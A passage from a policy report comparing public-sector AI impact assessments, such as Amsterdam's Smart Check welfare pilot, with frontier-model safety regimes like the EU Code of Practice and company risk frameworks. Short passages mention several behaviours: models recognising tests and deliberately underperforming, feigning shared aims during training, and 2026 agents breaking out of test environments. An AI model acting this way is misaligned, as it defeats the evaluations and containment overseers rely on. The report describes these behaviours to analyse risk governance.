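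The start date has been uncertain too. The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this type of high-risk use, including Article 27, until December 2027 at the latest. Two weeks later, the Dutch government still told the Eerste Kamer (2025) that users of new high-risk systems would have to assess effects on fundamental rights from August 2026. It was also recommending a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms and exploring whether to make such assessments more binding for particular types of algorithm.

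The United States briefly had a stronger duty under memorandum M-24-10, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024 to cover federal agencies' use of AI. For systems that affected people's rights, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and use the feedback in their decisions about the system. They could do this through methods such as public hearings, requests for comment or user testing. An agency was not supposed to use a system if the feedback led it to conclude that the system would do more harm than good. Agencies could consult representative groups where asking individuals would be impractical, as in fraud detection.

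Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. The administration changed seven weeks later, and on 3 April 2025 the budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. The new version kept impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to adopt them. It still required agencies to consult end users and the public, where appropriate, but no longer singled out affected communities. This matters because the end user of a fraud-detection system may be the official who reads its output. A later memorandum, M-26-04, set rules for buying large language models but did not restore the duty to consult affected communities.

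The earlier American rule came closest of these to what affected communities would want, but it lasted only four months past its compliance deadline. That was too short a time to show whether agencies would have consulted people seriously or treated the duty as paperwork.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted the people affected by a welfare algorithm although none of these duties required it to, and it kept unusually good records. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The three outlets obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

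When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decided whether the application looked suspicious enough to pass to investigators. Investigators could ask for bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and payments could be late during an investigation. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. The city hoped an algorithm could flag fewer applicants, more accurately. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

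The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated an applicant's risk score from 15 characteristics, using a type of model that lets staff see how each one affects the result. The developers left out nationality and gender, and tried to avoid details, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity. Amsterdam had reason to be careful because its earlier scorecard counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk.

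#### The council's objections

In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council formally advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections:

- The model used characteristics such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud.
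- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

Officials acted on the first point by removing age and other potentially discriminatory characteristics and using fewer characteristics overall. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But they went ahead with the project, and the council stopped taking part.

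The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the plan. In the investigation's account, the council representing benefit recipients was the only formal adviser to oppose it outright at that stage. Paul de Koning, who later managed the project, thought the council would never have accepted Smart Check because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Even if he was right, their objection to the system's purpose was still an answer to the consultation, and Amsterdam had no procedure for dealing with it.

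#### What the bias tests found

The city defined fairness as spreading the burden of wrongful investigations equally across groups. It tested its caseworkers as well as the model, which few authorities do before introducing an algorithm.

| Process tested | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants and men |
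| Model after correction | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch applicants |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving people with a Western nationality. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

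Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that this correction could hide other problems. A model that treats migrants fairly as a group might still treat migrant women unfairly, and nobody would notice without testing for that combination.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while staff reviewed the same applications. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction, against the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged. The journalists also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

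Accounts of the pilot's accuracy conflict. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city says on its platform that the model appeared to perform better and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they had the model and the pilot data and describe their results in more detail. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

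#### How much the consultation achieved

The Participation Council made the model less objectionable but did not stop it. The city says on its platform that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development, which seems fair for the choice of characteristics. It is harder to credit the council with ending the project, because officials overruled it in March 2022 and cancelled the pilot twenty months later, after their own tests had gone badly and de Zwart had also recommended stopping. The council may have helped indirectly, since Groot Wassink said that political parties would have been right to criticise a decision to continue with a biased algorithm. By the time it cancelled the pilot, the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

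This seems a good argument for giving such councils a veto, although the city discovered the bias among its caseworkers only because it carried on with the project. After the pilot, it went back to relying on the same caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias, then postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was unimpressed by the discovery, because the council had always said that the existing process discriminated. If officials had taken that claim seriously in 2021, they could have tested the caseworkers without building an algorithm.

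Van der Vliet and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They worried about benefits that did not keep up with prices, constant demands for paperwork, and officials who distrusted them. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A bias test could not have led to that suggestion, because it only compares how a system treats different groups.

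Benefit recipients' distrust of AI may also be hard to remove with safeguards. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

Amsterdam's register contributed little. Officials submitted Smart Check to it in spring 2023, a year after the Participation Council had told them to stop. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still contains the claim that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. It omits both the Participation Council's objection and the bias in the pilot,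 so readers cannot tell from it why the city abandoned the system.

### A workshop before access to NHS data

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, tried to give consultation more force. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) sets out a process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed collection of NHS scans that companies and researchers could use to develop AI. Anyone who wanted the data would have to complete an assessment first.

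Applicants would first write an assessment of what their system was for, whom it could help and how it could cause harm. The committee responsible for access to the data would then screen the applications. Applicants who passed would explain their project to patients and members of the public at a workshop, discuss its possible benefits and harms with them, and revise the assessment in light of the discussion. The committee would read the revised assessment before deciding on access. The assessment would be open to the public, and applicants would have to update it later.

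This design improves on Canada's questionnaire in two ways. First, applicants could not reach the final decision without going through the workshop, whereas a Canadian department can skip consultation and lose only a few points, which it may not need. Second, the NHS would organise the workshops and recruit the participants, so applicants could not select friendly colleagues. The timing is also sensible, because a team that does not yet have its data can still change its plans.

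However, the participants would only advise, so the committee could grant access over their objections. Some of the most important questions might also be hard to discuss so early. For example, patients could say whether they wanted an AI tool to read their scans, but nobody could yet tell them how often it would miss a tumour. The NHS would also have to pay for a workshop for every application that passed the first screening.

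The process is a good design for compulsory consultation, and the NHS announced in 2022 that it would trial it. However, there seems to be no published evaluation yet showing that a workshop changed a project or a decision about access.

### Consultation on narrow details

Amsterdam took advice on details but not on the main decision. This seems to be typical, judging by the review of 80 participatory AI projects summarised in *To be truly participative*. The review's count of narrow consultations does not show how useful the advice was. Even a small change can matter a great deal to the person it affects, such as an Amsterdam applicant whose age might have counted against them.

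Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues for starting with the people a system is most likely to harm, because they can suggest specific changes that also protect everyone else. The advice on year of birth fits that argument. Young also explains why consultation so often stays narrow. Many projects borrow from participatory design, which began in the Scandinavian labour movement of the 1970s as a way to give workers more power. Companies now use it largely to improve products they have already decided to make, so participants have little room to question a product's purpose. Community-based research gives people more control, but it tends to produce small systems for one place and is hard to apply to a product used around the world.

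Participation also tends to stop early. According to the essay on the 80 projects, communities usually take part in design, data collection and model development, but much less once a system is running. Control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system, even though later updates can change how it affects people. Amsterdam discontinued its Participation Council in 2024.

Money is part of the reason. The essay describes its author's work with communities in Malawi, where travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. The project is building a voice-based system for reporting crises, and community councils are intended to oversee its data, updates and deployment. These councils would have far more power than Amsterdam's had, but the essay calls the work an early experiment and leaves open whether they can decide quickly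 enough in an emergency and who will pay for them when the grants run out.

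## How do frontier safety regimes assess risk, and where can the public enter?

The company that develops a frontier model also assesses the model's risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, and judges whether the model stays within that limit. Regulators see the results, and outside experts check some of the work. The public has a few ways to take part, but most are optional for companies, and none guarantees people outside the company a say in how much risk to accept.

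The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out this process in detail. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. Companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

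The safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk and applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, according to their opening statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on AI risk.

### From identifying a risk to reporting it

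*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has each company write a frontier safety framework, which must set out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable and what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. The company then applies the framework to each model, including, for example, one that might help criminals break into hospital computer networks.

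The company starts by identifying the systemic risks. Every company must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These other risks count as systemic only if they come from the model's most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios, such as a gang using the model to shut down several hospitals at once.

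Next it analyses each risk. It gathers background information, such as how often criminals already attack hospitals, and tests whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a network. It works out how that ability could lead to harm, then estimates the probability and severity. These estimates can be a percentage and a sum of money, or a word such as "moderate".

Specialists run these tests. The chapter suggests that they have a relevant doctorate or publications, have designed a recognised test, or have worked in the field for three years. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

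The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For cyberattacks, it has to define measurable levels of hacking ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why using these levels keeps the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin because tests can miss what a model can do. If the risk is too high, the company has to restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards such as blocking certain requests, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

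By the time it releases the model, the company normally has to give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with the test results and a detailed justification for proceeding. The AI Office can ask for more evidence. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A Canadian department has to publish its AIA whether or not this would reduce risk.

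### The openings for the public

The table follows the order of the chapter and gives the number of each measure.

| Stage | Who acts | Opening for the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (1.1) | Company | Outside views on whether to proceed | State whether such views influence the decision, and by what process |
| Identifying risks (2.1) | Company | Information that reaches it through the AI Office, monitoring or incident reports | Take it into account |
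| Background information (3.1) | Company | Community consultations, lay interviews and surveys | Gather information by methods it chooses |
| Testing (3.2) | Company specialists and outside evaluators | None for people without technical skills, except as test subjects | Use qualified testers |
| Monitoring after release (3.5) | Company and outside evaluators | User feedback, dialogue with affected stakeholders | Consider these methods |
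| Accepting the risk (4.1) | Company | None | Write and justify its own criteria |
| Security safeguards (6.2) | Company | Rewards for finding security flaws | Offer them where appropriate, or use an alternative |
| Reporting (7.2, 9.1, 10.2) | Company, to the AI Office | Channels for reporting incidents, published summaries | Tell people about any channels, and publish where necessary |

Measure 3.1 comes closest to the methods that public authorities use. It lists eight ways to gather background information, starting with web searches and literature reviews. The last is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which a company could use to study how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. The eight are only examples, so a company could comply by reading the literature and interviewing some experts, without consulting anyone else.

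If a company does consult people, though, the results become part of the background information that Measure 3.2 requires it to use in designing its tests. Later measures require it to take this information into account when it estimates the risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. NEPA worked almost the other way round, since agencies had to invite comments but could leave a project unchanged whatever people said. The company doesn't have to act on the information, but if hospital staff have told it how long a ward can manage without its records, it would find it awkward to leave that out of its scenarios.

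The duty under Measure 3.5 is slightly stronger. Companies must monitor a model after release and at least consider eleven example methods, including "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders", anonymous reporting channels and public rankings of models. People can help show that the company underestimated a risk, and the company may then have to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but they cannot use this route to influence the original release.

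Measure 1.1 is the only one that deals directly with outside influence on the decision to proceed. The framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside actors, including governments, influence that decision, apart from the results of independent testing. A company could satisfy this measure by answering that nobody outside influences the decision. The report on each model must then state whether outside input informed the decision on that model. The newer Canadian form has a similar question about whether a department consulted the people it will affect, but the public can read the answer. Under the Code, the AI Office sees the full framework and the public may see only a summary.

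The language is more favourable to participation in the recitals, the introductory principles that guide how companies interpret the measures. There, signatories recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society" in understanding a model's effects. The chapter also uses the phrase "public participation" in an appendix on cybersecurity, where it refers to paying outsiders who find flaws in a company's software.

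Companies must identify who was affected when they report a serious incident. If the model contributed to an attack that badly disrupted a hospital, the company would have to make an initial report to the AI Office within two days and identify the victims or affected group. The chapter does not require the company to speak to the hospital beforehand.

The more binding provisions for outside involvement are for people with technical skills. After release, a company must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with fewer safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and cannot retaliate against those who follow the rules. It can normally delay their findings for no more than 30 business days. This may be the most useful part of the chapter for civil society groups. A patients' organisation,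 for example, could test something that worried its members if it found a partner with the right skills, such as a university laboratory, though the company would still select the evaluators.

### Who wrote the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, they describe several rounds of drafting over nine months, with feedback from companies, civil society and other independent experts. The drafting of the whole Code involved about a thousand participants. It was therefore far more open than the process the Code prescribes for companies.

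Participants had unequal access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the largest AI companies had separate workshops with the drafters, while most civil society groups had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. Companies have information the drafters needed, such as how long a test takes. But they also benefit from lighter duties, which is a reason to give their critics equal time.

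Rights groups also objected to the choice of risks. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination as a risk that every company had to assess, but the drafters later removed it. The final chapter mentions non-discrimination only as an example of what companies should consider when they look for further risks. This matters for participation because affected communities probably knew more about discrimination than about any other risk on the original list. The four that remain are mostly subjects for security specialists and AI researchers.

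The drafters wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with input from "relevant stakeholders including independent experts". Such a review would give the public another chance to influence the rules, though not a company's decision about a particular model.

### California and New York

Two American states also regulate frontier developers, mainly by requiring them to disclose their practices. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, including risk from models they use only inside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach.

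Neither law, as enacted, seems to oblige a developer to consult the public before it writes or changes its framework. California does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. This is the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder, with an added channel for reports. But because publication is compulsory in California, journalists and campaigners can read what a company has promised and point out when it breaks that promise, which the EU Code does not guarantee.

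These rules look alike partly because company frameworks came first. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, those frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies had built their frameworks around capability thresholds and expert tests, and legislators then made parts of that practice compulsory. Public consultation was not an established part of the practice, so legislators who wanted it would have had to add it.

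### What company frameworks commit to

In a study they updated in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0 to 100%, and two others checked all 780 scores.

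The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so many low scores reflect commitments that companies could have made but did not. The study also found that no company had a proper process for finding unidentified kinds of risk, with all scoring between 0 and 10% on that.

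Risk tolerance was one of the areas where companies did worst. The study checked whether each company had said how much risk it would accept and how it had chosen that level.

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Describes its risk tolerance in words | 75% | 0 of 12 |
| Attaches probabilities to the harms described | 10% | 9 of 12 |
| Gives both severity and probability as numbers | 0% | 12 of 12 |
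| Consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators | 10% | 11 of 12 |
| Justifies departures from norms in other industries | 0% | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. A one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-hundred chance would both fit that definition, though most people would presumably view them differently. xAI set a lower threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gave no tolerance for loss of control. No company documented how it had decided what it would tolerate.

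The consultation criterion covers both public consultation and guidance from regulators, so the eleven frameworks that scored zero included no mention of either. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to research and to information that companies share in industry forums, neither of which is public consultation. A company might have consulted the public without mentioning it in its framework. But a framework is where a company tells outsiders how it will make these decisions, so the absence of any commitment to public consultation from all 12 is good evidence that it was not normal practice.

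SaferAI's scoring gives consultation very little weight. The consultation criterion counts for 0.875% of the total once its weight is multiplied by those of the categories above it, so a company with a perfect consultation process would gain less than one percentage point. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment also gives consultation very little weight. SaferAI at least counts consultation as part of setting a risk tolerance, whereas Canadian departments earn points for it as a way of reducing risk.

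The study has other limits. It measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is sensible or the company keeps it. It scores a young field against industries with decades of experience. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. These limits cast little doubt on the zero scores for consultation, which depend on whether a framework mentions the subject at all.

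Researchers have also given the subject little attention. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves out communication and consultation to limit its scope. That is reasonable for a survey, but ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, treats them as part of every stage. If surveys omit the topic, funders and researchers may conclude that it is less urgent than improving tests.

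Signing the EU Code does not show that a company manages risk well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI and Mistral received failing grades, although both had signed the Code's safety and security chapter. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers.

### What changed in 2026

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy. The company replaced that policy in February 2026 and had revised the replacement four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies much more on published explanations and outside review than the May 2025 policy did. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that sets out the dangers it has considered, its evidence and its safeguards. It must also explain in the report whether the benefits of its models justify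 the remaining risks.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, collect comments from colleagues, and usually ask trusted outside experts for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. Both must approve the report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

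Full outside review is required when a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also ask for a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers must understand tests for dangerous capabilities, have reasons to be candid and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their own assessment, including whether they agree with the reasons for keeping parts of the report secret.

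These are real improvements in outside scrutiny, but the policy's main provisions include no public consultation. The February revision shows why that might matter. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise because it had come to think that a careful developer who stopped alone could let less careful ones set the pace. It explained its reasoning publicly at some length, but the policy gave people outside the company no formal opportunity to object before the change took effect.

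Readers did have some influence afterwards. Anthropic (2026) reports that they pointed out two unclear passages in the February text. In April the company clarified its threshold for automated AI research and confirmed that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It did not describe either change as significant in substance. The feedback was useful, but it probably came from people who follow AI policy closely enough to read such documents.

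Google DeepMind also updated its framework in April 2026. In an accompanying company post, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say that the framework builds on collaboration with experts. Judging by these two companies, the 2026 revisions expanded the role of outside specialists but did not change the public's role.

### What outside experts can establish

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed this argument with access to material that the public had not seen. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, which covered changes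 it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

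This is a strong argument for expert review. METR checked Anthropic's reasoning using material the public could not see, and publicly reported that a reassuring conclusion lacked adequate support. A citizens' panel without similar access and skills could not have done that. But METR assessed whether the company had shown that the risk was low, and its findings do not settle how low the risk should be before a company goes ahead.

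The method also depends on companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is probably easier than trusting a company's account of its own confidential information.

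### Why experts do most of the work

Technical skill is the most obvious reason. A dangerous model can look safe if its testers do not know how to bring out its full abilities. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, or behave during training as though they share their developers' aims when they do not. Evaluators need to know about these possibilities and may need to examine the model's internal workings. Even governments struggle to find people with these skills. The EU chapter's drafters urged the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that competition for talent was extremely tight.

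Experience is also less reliable here than in older industries. Stelling and colleagues note that airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible or global. People who would suffer from a catastrophe that has never happened cannot describe it the way Dutch parents described the benefits scandal. Specialists have to construct scenarios and test parts of them.

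Some of the evidence is itself dangerous. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to include questions about making one, and a detailed account of the model's answers could help an attacker. The EU chapter therefore requires outside evaluators to have security procedures and, if they need access to commercial secrets, to agree to protect them. But companies can redact material both to protect the public and to protect their own secrets. Anthropic's reasons for withholding material include public safety and intellectual property, and an ordinary reader often cannot tell how much was removed for each. Having an outside expert review the redactions seems sensible, at least while the expert is independent.

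The remaining reason is speed. In the Utah railway case, the final environmental statement came ten months after the draft. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026, and the EU chapter treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. A full public consultation on every model would either delay releases considerably or finish after the company had moved on to the next model. Some people would welcome the delay, but a developer that accepted it alone would fall behind competitors that did not.

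These reasons apply much more to testing a model than to choosing a risk tolerance. A doctorate in virology helps someone test a model but gives them no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies already publish many of their thresholds, so secrecy is not much of an obstacle to discussing them. The EU chapter requires a company to reassess its framework only once a year, unless something undermines the framework sooner, which leaves time to ask people outside the company about the limits it has set.

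## Can a public-sector impact assessment be applied to a frontier model?

A public-sector impact assessment would need changes before it could be applied to a frontier model. A department can complete Canada's AIA because it knows which decision its system supports and whom that decision affects. The developer of a frontier model usually knows neither. Conversely, an agency that applied the EU Code to a benefits system would get a useful estimate of how much harm to expect, but a claimant whom the system wrongly refused would have no way to object. Each method has parts that would improve the other, but combining them would be easier than working out whom to consult about a model that could affect anyone.

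### A general-purpose model in the Canadian form

A hypothetical company is about to release a model that writes software, answers medical questions, tutors schoolchildren and operates other programs unattended for hours, but it is unsure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. To assess the model, its staff use the questions that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat drafted in 2025.

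A company developing a frontier model would not legally have to complete Canada's public-sector impact assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions, and only when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A company could still complete the assessment voluntarily.

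A frontier developer would have difficulty from the first questions about the project. It must give its reasons for automating, and the options include clearing a backlog and cutting the cost of an existing programme. It must also describe its clients' needs and rate how well the system will meet them. But a model with hundreds of millions of users serves no single programme, and the users' needs have little in common. The question about whether malicious actors might exploit the system is relevant, but it takes a yes or no answer and uses fraud as its example. The developer must also say whether it considered doing the job without automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. Those are good questions for a frontier developer, and the EU Code has no equivalent.

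The next questions cover the system itself, and the company can tick every capability on the list, from image recognition to content generation. The boxes record which kinds of task a system performs but not how well, so a program that drafts form letters gets the same tick as a model that can plan a cyberattack. The questions about whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is hard to explain are easier, since the answer to both is yes.

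The decision area has one scored question, worth up to 8 points, on whether the decision concerns areas such as health services, social assistance, employment or policing. The company could truthfully tick none of these, because it makes no such decisions, or all of them, because its customers might use the model for all of them.

The impact questions all have the same problem. The company must say how reversible the effects of "the decision" are, how long they could last, and what proportion of clients the system will apply to. But the same model could give someone a bad recipe, whose effects are over by the next morning, or help someone engineer a pandemic, whose effects would be permanent. Because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives unknown answers the lowest score, the company's uncertainty about biological weapons would count in the model's favour.

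The company can answer most of the data questions, including who collected the training data and whether the system takes in personal information, but not whether the training data represent "the clients being served".

The form's scoring fits a frontier model badly. If the company gave the worst possible answers on the decision and its impact, because of the possible pandemic, and scored nothing elsewhere, it would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That is Level II, for moderate effects that are probably reversible. The worst answers on data and the algorithm would add 70 points and bring the total to 77%, just inside Level IV, the top level. The model would be equally dangerous in both cases, and the extra points would come from things like personal information and trade secrets.

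None of the scored questions measures how likely a severe harm is, so two models could get identical scores even if one were far more likely to cause mass deaths. The severity scale also stops at "very high impact", which has to cover both losing a disability pension and the destruction of a city. These limits matter less for the systems the form was meant for, because a department makes thousands of similar decisions, some of which will be wrong, and people can appeal them. Appeals can't reverse the deaths caused by a pandemic.

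In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada asked the government to require scenario planning and safety cases for advanced AI, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These requirements would make departments consider unlikely disasters, but only for systems that federal institutions use.

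Canada's directive exempts systems that are still being tested. This is sensible for a benefits model running on sample data, but in 2026 AI agents broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments.

The Level IV requirement for Treasury Board approval would transfer well to frontier models. Requiring outside approval would amount to licensing, and it would not depend on the rest of the questionnaire.

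The form becomes usable again when a department adopts the model for a particular job. According to the Government of Canada, the directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officials, but not one that directs clients to government websites. An existing system applied to a different service or a new group of clients falls under the directive as if it were new. One frontier model could therefore lead to fifty AIAs, each on a single service, and no department would have to consider what happens if the same flaw affects all fifty services at once.

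### A benefits system under the EU Code

The World Privacy Forum reports that Canada's veterans department has completed an AIA for a system that recommends whether to grant disability benefits. An agency might train such a system on several thousand past claims.

Like the first exercise, this one would have no legal basis. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the threshold for the safety chapter at 10^25 training operations. A laptop performing 100 billion operations a second would take about three million years to reach that threshold, but could probably train the benefits system in minutes. The EU covers benefits systems separately, under the rules on fundamental rights assessments.

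If the agency went ahead anyway, it would identify no systemic risks, because a wrongful refusal is not one of the four risks every company must assess and does not arise from highly advanced capabilities. The later steps apply only to risks identified in the first step, so the agency could stop there.

Some of the steps Samwald and colleagues set out work surprisingly well here. The agency would write scenarios, perhaps about claimants whose illness leaves few traces in medical records. It would estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and unlike a frontier developer, it would have past cases to count. If 2% of 100,000 decisions were wrongful refusals, 2,000 people would lose money they were entitled to. No question in the AIA requires a department to calculate that number. The agency would also have to define an acceptable level of risk in advance and leave a safety margin.

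The agency writes its own criteria, so it could declare 2% acceptable and proceed, even though the system would misjudge 2,000 people. The Code's suggested safeguards, which include filtering what a model produces and limiting who can use it, would do little for them. The Canadian directive, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets it out, entitles refused claimants to an explanation and a way to challenge the decision, but the Code does not. If a refusal seriously damaged people's health, the agency would have to report this to the AI Office within 15 days, but the reporting rules do not require it to tell the people affected.

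| | Canada's AIA | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | One system, as a department uses it for a type of decision | A general-purpose model and its foreseeable uses |
| Trigger | The system makes or supports administrative decisions about real clients | Systemic risk, in practice more than 10^25 training operations |
| Evidence | Staff answers to a questionnaire, with expert review from Level II | Tests of the model, scenarios, and estimates of probability and severity |
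| Who is heard | Colleagues and outside groups the department chooses | Mainly specialists, with lay consultation optional |
| What is published | The completed AIA, plus the expert review or a summary from Level II | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What follows | Safeguards that depend on the level, and a way for people to challenge decisions | The company proceeds if it judges the risk acceptable, and otherwise restricts, withholds or changes the model |

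Canada could usefully adopt the EU's estimate of how many people a system will harm, and the EU could adopt Canada's compulsory publication. Neither would gain much from the other's approach to consultation. In May 2026 the Canadian form's maximum mitigation score was 77 points, up from 75, but a department could still earn the full deduction without consulting anyone.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

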